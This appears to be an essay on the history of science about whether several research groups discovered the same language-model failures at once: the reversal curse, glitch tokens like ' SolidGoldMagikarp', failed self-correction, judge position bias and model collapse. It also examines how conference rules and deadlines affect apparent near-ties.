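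That group had presented an early version of its work, *Out-of-Context Meta-Learning in Large Language Models* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2023), at a conference workshop. The paper's abstract does not mention word order, so the interest the two groups clearly shared was in how models use facts from fine-tuning that the prompt does not repeat. Krasheninnikov and colleagues later described the set-up in *Taken out of context* as similar to their own.

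A shared stimulus can lead groups working independently to make the same discovery at about the same time. Suppose two laboratories read a paper reporting that fine-tuned models can answer questions about the facts they were trained on. Every question in the paper follows the word order of the training text, so the obvious next test is to reverse the questions. Both laboratories run this test in the same week, without knowing about each other, and find that the model fails. They are independent of each other because each would have run the test without the other, but perhaps neither would have run it that year without the paper.

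Let s be the probability that the paper has appeared. Suppose each laboratory runs the test with probability p if it has and q if it has not, and that they make these decisions separately. The probability that both find the failure is then

P(both) = s · p² + (1 − s) · q²

With the invented values s = 0.5, p = 0.6 and q = 0.02, each laboratory finds the failure with probability 0.31. If the two findings were statistically independent, both would occur with probability 0.31², or about 0.10. The formula gives 0.18, almost twice as high, even though the laboratories never communicate. Such a pair still counts as two independent discoveries, but it is weaker evidence that the failure was ripe for discovery than two discoveries with unrelated origins.

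Suppose somebody from the second laboratory mentions the result over lunch, the day before the first laboratory was going to run its test. The first laboratory would have found the failure anyway, so it is still independent by the definition. But an outsider could distinguish it from a laboratory that got the idea at lunch only by seeing something dated before the lunch, such as a list of planned experiments. The Cambridge result presents roughly the same difficulty. Krasheninnikov and colleagues published their code, and if the repository's history goes back far enough, it might show when they first varied the word order.

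How obvious the reversed question was in 2023 is open to dispute. Evans called the reversal curse "a basic result once you start exploring this space". Commenting on the forum post by Berglund and colleagues, Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the internal workings of models, found it "pretty unsurprising" given how models store facts. One of the paper's authors pointed out there that people had not noticed the curse until then. All these comments came after the result, and hindsight can make a test seem more obvious than it was. The reversed question may have been obvious only to people who were already asking what models can infer from their training data. If so, that shared interest would explain much of the coincidence.

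### Independent evidence

A second finding can be good evidence even if it was not an independent discovery. If a researcher hears about the reversal curse from a friend and tests it with a completely different method, the test is still a strong check on whether the effect is real, because the second method is unlikely to go wrong for the same reason as the first. Conversely, if two groups that have never been in contact use the same faulty data set, they may independently find an effect that does not exist.

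Berglund and colleagues write of "complementary evidence from independent work on influence functions and model editing". "Independent" is best read here as describing the evidence. They list as weaknesses their own use of fine-tuning and synthetic data, and Grosse's reliance on a series of approximations and private models. An artefact of fine-tuning would not produce an asymmetry in influence estimates for a model that had not been fine-tuned. If each method had a one in ten chance of showing a false asymmetry, for unrelated reasons, both would do so only one time in a hundred. This calculation is the same whether or not Evans and Grosse had talked.

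In the 2024 revision, Krasheninnikov and colleagues at Cambridge added a different kind of evidence from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect information in a model's internal activity. They asked the model questions about a variable and tested whether a probe could identify which tag had accompanied that variable's definition in training. The probe succeeded when the variable came before the tag in the definitions, but failed when the tag came first, as in their usual set-up. They interpreted this difference as consistent with the reversal curse. They knew about the curse by then, so this was not an independent discovery, but the probe results do not depend on how anyone scores the model's answers.

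### The number of independent finders

Evans has credited different groups at different times. His forum comment lists his own group, Grosse's and Krasheninnikov's at Cambridge. The 2026 guide describes Allen-Zhu and Li, Grosse's group and his own as co-discoverers, but not Krasheninnikov's. The omission is weak evidence that he changed his mind, because the guide gives each paper only a few lines.

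The record supports between two and four independent finders. Berglund's group and Allen-Zhu and Li each showed that a model fails on reversed questions. Each had done most of the work before the other's paper was public, and there is no documented contact between them. Grosse and colleagues are a third if strong evidence of the underlying asymmetry counts as a finding. The Cambridge group is a fourth only if it had its word-order result before it heard about the reversal curse, and the main evidence that it did is Evans's statement.

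## Glitch tokens: noticing a failure and reporting it

All four groups in the reversal curse case wrote papers, so it is clear who claimed what and when. The history of glitch tokens is messier. A glitch token is an entry in a model's vocabulary that rarely appeared in its training data and that triggers strange output. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which includes the leading space. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) announced in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* on 5 February that GPT models had trouble repeating this string and many others like it, and called the failure "previously undocumented". But people on Twitter were discussing the same token nearly four days earlier, and in December 2021 another researcher had already suggested why such tokens exist. The number of discoverers therefore depends on what counts as discovering a failure.

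### How a vocabulary comes to contain strings the model never learns

Developers build a vocabulary from one body of text and then train the model on another, usually much larger. If a string appears thousands of times in the first and almost never in the second, it stays in the vocabulary but the model learns almost nothing about it.

SolidGoldMagikarp was a Reddit user who posted in r/counting, a forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. The most active member, davidjl123, posted 163,477 times, and " davidjl" is also a glitch token. After the announcement, readers found a copy of the forum's leaderboard that contained several of the glitch tokens. They suggested that these usernames appeared often enough in the tokenizer's sample to get their own tokens, and that OpenAI then filtered out the comments, which were mostly bare numbers, before training. This is a guess about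 what OpenAI did, but it explains the names well. Other glitch tokens seem to come from the code of online shops, the log files of computer games and a Japanese mobile game called Puzzle & Dragons.

The merging procedure also produces such entries by itself, because it builds long tokens out of shorter ones and keeps the shorter ones. " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 in the GPT-2 vocabulary, and " TheNitromeFan", another Reddit user, is number 42,090. Once the longer token exists, the tokenizer uses it for nearly every mention of the name, and the model hardly ever sees the shorter one. A later search of a public recreation of GPT-2's training data found the token " practition" only 13 times, mostly in misspellings, because the correct words "practitioner" and "practitioners" have their own tokens.

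A model represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2) that starts out random and changes during training. There are two such vectors for each token i. The input vector eᵢ represents the token when it appears in the text, and the output vector uᵢ serves to score it as a possible next token. If h is the vector the model computes from the text so far, the score and probability of token i are

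zᵢ = uᵢ · h,  pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training changes both vectors according to how the penalty L depends on them:

∂L/∂eᵢ = 0 if token i is not in the text so far

∂L/∂uᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) h, where yᵢ is 1 if token i came next and 0 if it did not

The input vector of a token that never occurs therefore keeps its initial value, unless the developers use weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights towards zero. The output vector does change, because yᵢ is always 0 for such a token, so every training step subtracts a little of h from uᵢ and lowers the token's score. Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that all unseen tokens get similar updates, so their output vectors drift in roughly the same direction.

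The model therefore has two problems when someone asks it to repeat a glitch token. The vector it receives contains almost no information about which token it was given, and it has learned never to produce that token.

Some models, including GPT-2, use a single vector for both purposes. In these models, the output updates move an unseen token's vector away from its starting value.

### From clusters to " SolidGoldMagikarp"

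Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found glitch tokens by accident at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, while working on a way to generate prompts that would make a model produce a chosen word. Their method adjusts the input vectors step by step while keeping them close to those of real tokens, and it relies on tokens with related meanings having nearby vectors.

To examine this, Rumbelow asked Watkins to help sort the vectors into clusters with the k-means algorithm, which starts with k provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats these steps until the clusters barely change. They then looked up the token closest to each cluster's centre, expecting it to be typical of the group. Instead, the same few odd strings came up in run after run, and most of them did not belong to the cluster whose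 centre they were closest to.

They first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the shortest vectors. They then guessed that many of the tokens had vectors among the closest to the average of all 50,257, which was right for GPT-J, an open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary. Readers later pointed out that this is an example of hubness, a known effect in high-dimensional data where a few points are near neighbours of very many others. Music retrieval researchers had met it years before, when their system kept returning one Joni Mitchell song.

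Web searches for the strings found little, so the pair asked ChatGPT, which answered that " SolidGoldMagikarp" was the word "distribute". Watkins (2024), in *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, dates this to a Monday in mid-January 2023, about three weeks before the announcement.

They then asked davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to repeat the strings, using twelve different wordings. It responded that it had not heard, gave an unrelated word ("idiosyncrasy" for " guiIcon"), or produced a different glitch token. When asked to repeat "StreamerBot", it output "You're a jerk." The same prompt sometimes gave different answers, even though they had set the temperature to 0, which should make the model always choose the most probable token. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected small rounding errors, which matter more when several answers are almost equally probable. One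 reader reported similar variation with ordinary prompts, so glitch tokens probably just make this existing variation easier to see.

After collecting these curiosities, they ran the whole vocabulary through davinci-instruct-beta and discarded every token it could repeat, which left a few thousand. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which narrowed them to 374. They judged 241 to be "merely confused", mostly word fragments such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". They called the other 133 "truly weird", but admitted that the boundary was fuzzy.

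Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, also ran a controlled test on models not trained to follow instructions. Each prompt showed three examples of a string followed by its copy, then a string for the model to copy.

| Model | 85 anomalous tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

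The nonsense strings are the more useful comparison because they show that the models can copy strings that mean nothing. GPT-J, the largest of the three models, did worst on the anomalous tokens but copied everything else perfectly.

The follow-up also found that the anomalous tokens' distance from the average vector differed between models. In GPT-J they were about 0.06 away, against a typical distance of 1.00. In GPT-2 XL they were about 3.3 away, against a typical 1.84, which put them among the farthest tokens. GPT-J keeps separate input and output vectors, while GPT-2 uses one vector for both, so the output updates might explain the difference. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because many of the anomalous tokens were unusually close to the average in GPT-2 small, which also uses a single vector.

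Nine days after the announcement, *explaining solidgoldmagikarp by looking at it from random* proposed a neat reason why a model might be unable to produce some tokens at all. Suppose a token's output vector lies inside the cloud formed by the others, so that it is a weighted average of them, uᵢ = Σⱼ λⱼuⱼ, where the weights λⱼ are not negative and add up to 1. Then

uᵢ · h = Σⱼ λⱼ (uⱼ · h) ≤ maxⱼ (uⱼ · h)

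Whatever h is, some other token scores at least as high. The post tested this by having a GPT model choose a next token three million times, each time from a random internal state. The model never chose 510 of the 50,257 tokens, including 85 of the 133 weird ones. When the vocabulary was replaced with random vectors, the model chose every vector at least 16 times.

This leaves 48 weird tokens that the model did choose, so being inside the cloud is at most part of the explanation. Watkins also found in late 2023 that davinci-instruct-beta, which had changed slightly in the meantime, repeated one of the strings correctly about 97% of the time. He had wrongly believed that GPT-3 could not do this.

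### Who knew before 5 February

Someone in the Twitter thread called " SolidGoldMagikarp" a favourite token, noted that it had been a single token since GPT-2, and credited @nabla_theta, the handle of Leo Gao, a co-founder of the research group EleutherAI. Another message suggested, as a "fun exercise", trying to get GPT-3 to repeat the token. A further message, posted at 00:57 UTC on 2 February, reported that "weird tokens like this" could reveal which instruction-following model came from which base model. Rumbelow and Watkins posted their announcement at 22:02 UTC on 5 February.

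The writer of the message about telling models apart was almost certainly a pseudonymous researcher known as janus, who reported the same results in *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*. The idea is that models descended from the same base model should make the same odd mistakes. When janus asked for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and started the answer with "The word is", text-davinci-002 gave a 99.99% probability to "dis", the start of "disperse", and text-davinci-003 gave 99.84% to "dist", the start of "distribute". Their common base model, code-davinci-002, gave each of these a probability of about a third, while the other four base models gave each less than 0.1%. The method failed to identify the base of two other models, including davinci-instruct-beta.

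This was a new use for the failure rather than a separate discovery of it. The post credits the tokens to Watkins and "Jessica Mary", meaning Rumbelow, so janus must have heard about their work at least three days before it was public. Watkins and Rumbelow also credit janus with remarking that the instruction-following models were "particularly deranged". They could have added that credit later, since they edited their post at least once, but the message of 2 February shows that word of their work had already spread.

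Gao's role is harder to judge. He may have come across the string years earlier while reading through the vocabulary, as anyone could have. But the suggestion to have GPT-3 repeat it matches the test that Rumbelow and Watkins had been running for at least two weeks, in an office where Watkins recalls Rumbelow announcing one of the results to the whole room. EleutherAI also carried janus's post on its website, so the news had an obvious route to him and the others in the thread. Both sides picked the same token out of more than a hundred, so they may also have had a common source, although the token's name is memorable enough that two people might well choose it separately. A dated message from before mid-January would settle the question, but without one the thread is poor evidence of independent discovery.

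The document of December 2021 is better evidence. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had examined the weights of GPT-2 small and found a crowded spot in the space of token vectors. The document describes it as a kind of wastebasket for strings that were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but perhaps not in the training text, and mentions strings from Puzzle & Dragons and from a bridal shop's website. Rumbelow and Watkins offered essentially the same explanation fourteen months later, apparently without knowing of the document, since a reader supplied the link under their post. But the researcher had deliberately studied only a few sets of weights, and not what the rest of the model did with them, and so had no reason to find out that a model would behave strangely when given these tokens.

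### Four acts of discovery

"Discovery" here covers at least four acts: noticing an oddity, recognising it as an instance of a repeatable failure, explaining why it happens, and publishing it where others can use it. The order can vary, and different people can do each one.

Several people noticed something odd, including Gao and the Redwood researcher. The creator of TPPStreamerBot, a Reddit bot whose name became a glitch token, had once typed an unrelated username into a text-completion website and been surprised to see the bot's name in the result. Users of a ChatGPT forum may also have run into a similar token in January 2023. None of these people is known to have followed up. Language models produce so many strange answers that an isolated one is easy to dismiss.

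Only Rumbelow and Watkins are on record as recognising the failure. They showed that it affected a whole class of tokens, gave a procedure for finding them and listed the results so that others could check. This was the decisive step under the definition of a failure mode, because until then nobody could state the conditions that produced the strange output. Janus wrote of "weird tokens" in the plural before the announcement, but had learned of the class from Rumbelow and Watkins.

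The explanation was the most clearly duplicated part. The Redwood document gave it in 2021, and Rumbelow and Watkins put it forward in 2023 as "possible" and "partial". janus mentions that it was also the first instinct of both janus and Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher. janus and Armstrong had already heard about the tokens, so their agreement shows that the explanation was easy to find once one knew the facts, but not that either would have found the failure.

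Only Rumbelow and Watkins wrote up the failure for others to use. The thread was public almost four days before their post, so it has priority if only the first public date counts. A reader could learn from it that several models gave the wrong word for one token and that tokens like it could help to tell models apart, but not which other tokens were affected or how to find them. Rumbelow and Watkins's post briefly became one of the ten highest-rated ever on the forum LessWrong, and within days readers had traced the usernames, suggested mechanisms and found more tokens.

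On this evidence, the discovery of glitch tokens as a failure mode was a singleton, even though other people noticed some of the tokens and at least one had already explained them. It would be a mistake to count the Twitter thread as a second discovery because of its date. A list of multiples will contain many such mistakes if it doesn't record whether each person noticed, explained or reported the failure.

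### Why early 2023

OpenAI had published GPT-2's vocabulary in 2019, so anyone could have read through it and found " SolidGoldMagikarp" more than three years earlier. It is not obvious why nobody reported the failure in that time.

Land and Bartolo confirmed far fewer problem tokens in GPT-2, the model the vocabulary was made for, than in GPT-J, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" was not among the GPT-2 tokens. The mismatch between vocabulary and training text grew when developers reused the vocabulary for models trained on different text.

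People also had to be able to notice the failure. Rumbelow and Watkins found that GPT-2 and GPT-J almost never repeated one of these strings when simply asked to, which was unsurprising because those models had not learned to follow instructions. Failing to repeat a word stands out only when the model can repeat nearly every other word. The three-example prompts show that a careful researcher could have measured the effect without such a model, but would first have needed a reason to look. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, let anyone encounter the failure by typing a question.

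That opportunity ended on 14 February 2023, when ChatGPT began repeating the strings correctly. Watkins now thinks this happened because OpenAI switched to a newer vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, in which most of the old strings were no longer single tokens, and not in response to the announcement, as many people assumed. If Watkins is right, ChatGPT mishandled " SolidGoldMagikarp" for only eleven weeks.

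ChatGPT's release makes early 2023 a plausible time for the discovery, but it does not explain why these two researchers made it. They found the tokens through a clustering exercise on GPT-J, which had been available since 2021, and consulted ChatGPT only because a web search had failed. Someone could have done the exercise a year earlier, and the Redwood researcher had come close. By January 2023, however, someone with a list of strange tokens could easily ask a capable chatbot about them, which was new.

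### Later vocabularies

Switching vocabularies did not remove every glitch token from OpenAI's models. In June 2023, Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* reported that GPT-4 misread this string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

Land and Bartolo largely automated the search in 2024. They started from the known glitch tokens and cited two of the pair's posts, so theirs was follow-up work, not another independent discovery. For models with separate input and output vectors, their method looks for tokens with unusually short input vectors. For models that use one vector for both, it looks for tokens whose vectors point in nearly the same direction as those of entries known to be unused. It then asks the model to repeat each token in the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary. A token counts as confirmed if the model always gives it a probability below 1%.

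They checked the shortcut on OLMo, a model whose training data are public. Testing nearly the whole vocabulary confirmed 191 glitch tokens, and testing only the most suspicious 2% found 175 of them. More importantly, their indicators correlated closely with how often each token occurred in the training data. This directly tested the idea that glitch tokens are rare in training, which had been a plausible guess since 2021.

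Their results also allow a comparison between models that share a vocabulary but learned from different text.

| Vocabulary | Model | Confirmed tokens | Candidates tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 49 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 | 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 | 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 | 993 |

EleutherAI built the GPT-NeoX vocabulary from the same data set it used to train the model, and only 10 tokens failed. OLMo's developers used that vocabulary with different training text, and 178 failed. The models differ in other ways too, but this is what one would expect if the mismatch between vocabulary and training text were the main cause.

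Larger vocabularies tend to contain more such tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which has about 128,000 tokens, and 3,161 in the smallest Gemma model, which has 256,000. Some of these are spare entries that developers add on purpose, so the totals overstate how many are accidental. In most models, the confirmed tokens made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

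The failure still occurred two years after the announcement. In January 2025, Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, described an exploration of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which share a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. A request to repeat the token " Nameeee" sometimes produced an emoji and sometimes a mathematical expression. The test was the same as before, but by then anyone who tried it knew what to look for.

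## Other failures reported by several groups within weeks

In October 2023, the same month the Cambridge group posted its word-order result, two groups reported that GPT-4 often gives worse answers after reviewing its own work. Earlier that year, other researchers had reported that a model comparing two answers may favour one because of its position. Several groups also found in 2023 that models degrade when trained on text written by models. The evidence that these reports coincided is more mixed than for the reversal curse, partly because it is less clear which dates to compare and how close they must be.

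### Models that review their own reasoning

Several papers in 2023 claimed that a language model can improve its answers by criticising them and trying again. The idea is appealing because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, using standard question sets including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge). They asked a model to answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again in light of the review.

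Huang's group found that some of the earlier successes depended on what they call oracle labels. The procedure in those studies compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. The models Huang's group tested also improved with oracle labels, but without them accuracy fell or at best stayed the same.

In the same month, *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, where the task is to colour a set of points so that no two connected points share a colour. The researchers generated 100 graphs of 10 to 17 points. GPT-4 proposed a colouring, checked it in a separate prompt, and used the criticism in its next attempt, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4's checks with a program that correctly judged every colouring.

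| Model and task | First answer | After its own review | With an outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, graph colouring | 16% | 1% | about 40% |

A little algebra shows how much these drops reveal. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, b the share of right answers that the review turns into wrong ones, and f the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Then

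accuracy after review = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

and the review helps only if f/b > a/(1 − a). Oracle labels set b to zero, so accuracy can't fall. For GPT-4 on GSM8K, a is 0.955, and the model would have to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. A fairly good checker could fail that test. In graph colouring the threshold is only about 0.19, and GPT-4 still fell from 16% to 1%, which is much stronger evidence that it could not tell right answers from wrong ones. Stechly and colleagues also tested this directly by showing GPT-4 100 correct colourings. It accepted two of them.

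GPT-4's drop on GSM8K is also less dramatic than it looks, because Huang and colleagues used a sample of 200 questions, so the drop amounts to 13 questions. Results also depended on the wording of the review prompt. With one wording, the later GPT-4 Turbo went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question. For the stronger models, the safer conclusion is that reviewing their own answers didn't help. It clearly harmed weaker models such as Llama-2, which fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K with the default prompt.

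The two groups also reached similar explanations for the gains that others had reported. Stechly and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 only that its colouring was wrong worked nearly as well as listing every error. Asking for 15 separate colourings and letting the program pick a correct one did about as well, at 40%. The benefit apparently came from having more attempts, with very little from the criticism. Huang's group examined a method in which several copies of a model debate an answer. It scored 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses, whereas a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

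These reports describe the same failure under the test used for the reversal curse, since both state the same condition (a model reviews its reasoning without outside information) and the same result (it fails to improve). In discussing earlier research, neither paper calls any other work concurrent. Both appeared in October, so they were at most 30 days apart. Huang's group reports accessing GPT-4 on 29 August, so its experiments were under way before either paper was public.

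The title of *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) contradicts this finding, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "self-correction blind spot". The numbers above come from 2023 models and do not show how well current models check their work.

### Judges that favour a position

Researchers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, because human judges are slow and expensive. Such a judge has position bias if it tends to prefer an answer because of where it appears. Researchers test for this by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders and checking whether the verdict changes.

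*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), posted in May, reports this test on ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both gave conflicting verdicts when the answers swapped places, though GPT-4 did so less often. GPT-4 was especially unreliable when the answers' scores were no more than one point apart. The order had little effect when one answer was much better. This makes it hard to rank good models, because such models tend to produce answers of similar quality.

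*OffsetBias* (2024) credited three papers with identifying position bias, and dated one to 2023 and two to 2024. Those may be the years of formal publication, so the papers could have first appeared within weeks of each other or more than a year apart.

The number of finders also depends on how broadly one defines the failure. *Hearing the Order* (2025) groups the bias of model judges with several related effects. Models may also change their answers when somebody reorders the options in a multiple-choice question, rearranges the examples in a prompt, or moves a passage within a long text. The paper cites well over a dozen papers on these effects, and averaging a model's answers over different orders of the options reduces the bias. But finding that a judge prefers the first answer does not show that a model overlooks a passage in the middle of a long document. Treating all these effects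 as one discovery would give it many finders over a long period, so it would no longer be a near-tie.

The bias persists, although it varies between models. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.024). GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which could easily happen by chance. But the study found significant position effects for both judges on 24 of the 29 individual questions. A judge that prefers the first answer on some questions and the second on others can show little bias on average.

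This is the weakest of the three examples of simultaneous discovery. The May 2023 paper clearly reports the failure, and others have received credit for the same finding, but we can't tell from citation years alone whether the reports appeared close together in time.

### Models trained on the output of models

Developers train new language models on text from the internet, some of which was written by earlier models. Several groups studied what happens when this cycle repeats. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) summarizes their results as showing that models slowly get worse over successive generations. One symptom is the loss of rare content from the original data.

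A simplified example shows why. Suppose a phrase occurs once in 1,000 sentences, and a model that has learned all the frequencies perfectly writes 1,000 new sentences. The probability that none of them contains the phrase is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

If the next model learns only from the new sentences, it cannot recover a phrase missing from them. The phrase has about an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds, while a phrase that occurs in every tenth sentence is almost certain to survive them. This example leaves out the other errors that real models make.

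The example also suggests a remedy, which is to keep the original sentences in the training data when adding the new ones. Later papers proposed this, including *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). The failure therefore occurs under narrower conditions than the early warnings suggested. It depends on model output replacing human text, and adding model output to human text is much safer.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) credits Alemohammad and colleagues and Bertrand and colleagues with the observation that generative models degrade on their own outputs, and cites Shumailov and colleagues for the link to forgetting. All three references are dated 2023. The reference list of *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* adds a fourth group, Martínez and colleagues, with preprints from March and June of that year. The March preprint, *Combining generative artificial intelligence (AI) and the internet*,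 has a subtitle about whether this was heading towards "evolution or degradation".

*A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026) cites both a 2023 preprint by Shumailov's group, *The curse of recursion*, and a 2024 article in *Nature* with a different title. Even going by the preprint's date, papers from the same year can be up to twelve months apart, so the groups were contemporaries but did not necessarily make the same discovery within weeks.

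### How close is close enough

The best starting point for deciding whether two findings were simultaneous is the date each became public, because other groups could not have learned of it earlier without private contact. The date someone first noticed the failure would be more informative about the discovery, but few papers record it.

How wide the window should be depends on how quickly somebody could have responded. Let t₁ and t₂ be the first public dates of two findings, and let r be the shortest time in which a competent group could read the earlier report, run its own experiment and write up the results. The findings are simultaneous if

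|t₂ − t₁| < r

or if dated evidence shows that the later group was already working on the question before t₁. The second condition is needed because a slow group may begin first and publish months later.

The response time r varies a great deal. To test whether GPT-4 can correct its own colourings, a group needs at most 1,600 requests for colourings in each feedback condition, plus requests for the checks. It could run these in a few days and write a short paper within a month. Influence estimates for a model with 52 billion weights would take far longer. A gap of 30 days is therefore enough time to respond to another group's self-correction paper, but too short for a study like Grosse's.

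By this standard, the two September papers on the reversal curse are clearly simultaneous, since they appeared four days apart, far less than r for experiments of that size. The self-correction papers are probably simultaneous too. The second group might just have had time to respond to the first within the month, but each group used a distinctive set-up, and both presented their work as a test of the earlier optimistic claims. The dates for position bias and training on model output are too coarse to show whether those discoveries were simultaneous.

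Groups that reported a failure simultaneously in this sense can't have learned of it from each other's publications, but they may still have talked, as some of the reversal curse groups did.

### What conferences treat as contemporaneous

Conferences face a similar problem when they decide whether authors should have compared their work with a recent paper. Their answers differ, and some have changed within a few years.

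ICLR told reviewers for its 2024 conference that papers from the previous four months counted as contemporaneous. Its 2025 guidance also said four months, but the dates it gave (1 July to 1 October 2024) were only three months apart. ICLR shortened the window to two months in its 2026 reviewer guide. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, uses three months. NeurIPS (2026) sets a calendar date instead.

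| Venue | When a paper counts as contemporaneous | Treatment of preprints |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | Published on or after 28 May 2023, for a deadline of 28 September | No comparison required if the paper is only on arXiv |
| ICLR 2026 | Published on or after 24 July 2025, for a deadline of 24 September | No comparison required if the paper is only on arXiv |
| ACL | Appeared less than three months before the deadline | Same window as for refereed papers |
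| NeurIPS 2026 | Appeared online after 1 March 2026 | Same rule as for published papers |

These rules protect authors from unfair rejection, but most of them are a poor guide to whether one group could have learned from another. Under ICLR's rule, authors need not compare their work with a preprint that has been on arXiv for a year, however widely it has been read. This exemption would have covered Grosse's August 2023 preprint at any later ICLR with the same rule, as long as the preprint remained unpublished elsewhere. Similarly, ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to ACL's conferences, advises reviewers to treat a missing reference as a problem only if the paper was formally published, not merely posted on arXiv, at least three months before the deadline.

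The NeurIPS policy comes closest to the historian's concern. It treats any paper that influenced a submission as prior work, however recent, and checks submissions that closely resemble contemporaneous papers more carefully for plagiarism or missing credit. But reviewers seldom know what influenced a submission unless the authors tell them. ACL also requires authors to credit work that influenced them. It excuses them from detailed comparisons with papers inside its three-month window, but still expects them to cite and discuss those papers where feasible. ICML, another large machine learning conference, asks reviewers whether a paper is properly positioned among "prior/concurrent literature".

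For the reversal curse, the count of multiples depends on the length of the window. Grosse's paper came out 45 days before Berglund's and 77 days before the Cambridge group's. A two-month window would include only the first pair, and a three-month window would include both. A conference's choice between these windows doesn't change anyone's experiments, so the count is weak evidence of how the discoveries happened. A better question is what the later group could have done in the time available.

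### Deadlines

According to the ICLR author guide, abstracts for ICLR 2024 were due on 21 September 2023 and full papers on 28 September. Berglund and colleagues posted their preprint on the day abstracts were due, and Allen-Zhu and Li posted theirs four days later, three days before the full-paper deadline. Much of the four-day gap may therefore be due to the conference deadlines.

The connection is fairly clear for Berglund's group, whose paper appeared at that conference, and less clear for Allen-Zhu and Li, whose paper appeared at ICLR a year later. They had submitted it for internal review at Meta on 18 September, which would fit an attempt to meet the deadline, but Meta's review process could also have determined the timing.

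Deadlines can produce near-ties very easily. Suppose two groups make the same finding on random days of the same year and post it at once. The probability that they post within seven days of each other is

2(7/365) − (7/365)² ≈ 0.04

Now suppose both groups wait for the next of three evenly spaced conference deadlines and post that week. They will post in the same week whenever their findings fall in the same third of the year, which has a probability of one in three. The deadlines make a near-tie about nine times as likely without changing when either group made its discovery. Real groups do not all wait for deadlines, so the true effect is smaller, but a four-day gap is still much less surprising in late September than in mid-July.

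The deadline can explain why the two groups posted four days apart instead of several weeks apart, but not why they were studying the same question in the same season. Both already had related work under way by July, and their research would have overlapped just as much if one of them had posted in November.

Other rules push publication dates apart. For deadlines before 12 January 2024, ACL prohibited authors from posting a preprint under their own names from one month before the deadline until they learned the outcome. A group that finished its experiments during this period had to post anonymously or wait. Groups that finished earlier had a reason to post just before the ban began, and ACL worried that some would post placeholders to claim ideas, which it called "flag planting". ACL Rolling Review lifted the ban starting with its 15 February 2024 cycle. Two findings from 2023 may therefore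 have become public months apart because one group was submitting to an ACL conference and the other was not.

ICLR had no such ban, and its deadline still falls in September. The most recent was 16 September 2026, according to the ICLR guidelines for 2027. Submissions rose from 7,304 for ICLR 2024 to 19,814 for ICLR 2026, according to the *ICLR 2024 Venue Overview* and *ICLR 2026 statistics* from Paper Copilot, a site that compiles conference statistics. With more papers due on the same day, near-ties in September should be more common now than in 2023, even if researchers are no more likely to have the same ideas.

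### Common triggers

Discoveries can also cluster because several groups respond to the same event, such as the release of a new model. Stechly and colleagues chose GPT-4 partly because of recent claims about its "emergent" reasoning abilities. Position bias in judges could attract attention only once models were good enough to use as judges, and the May 2023 paper came out two months after OpenAI released GPT-4.

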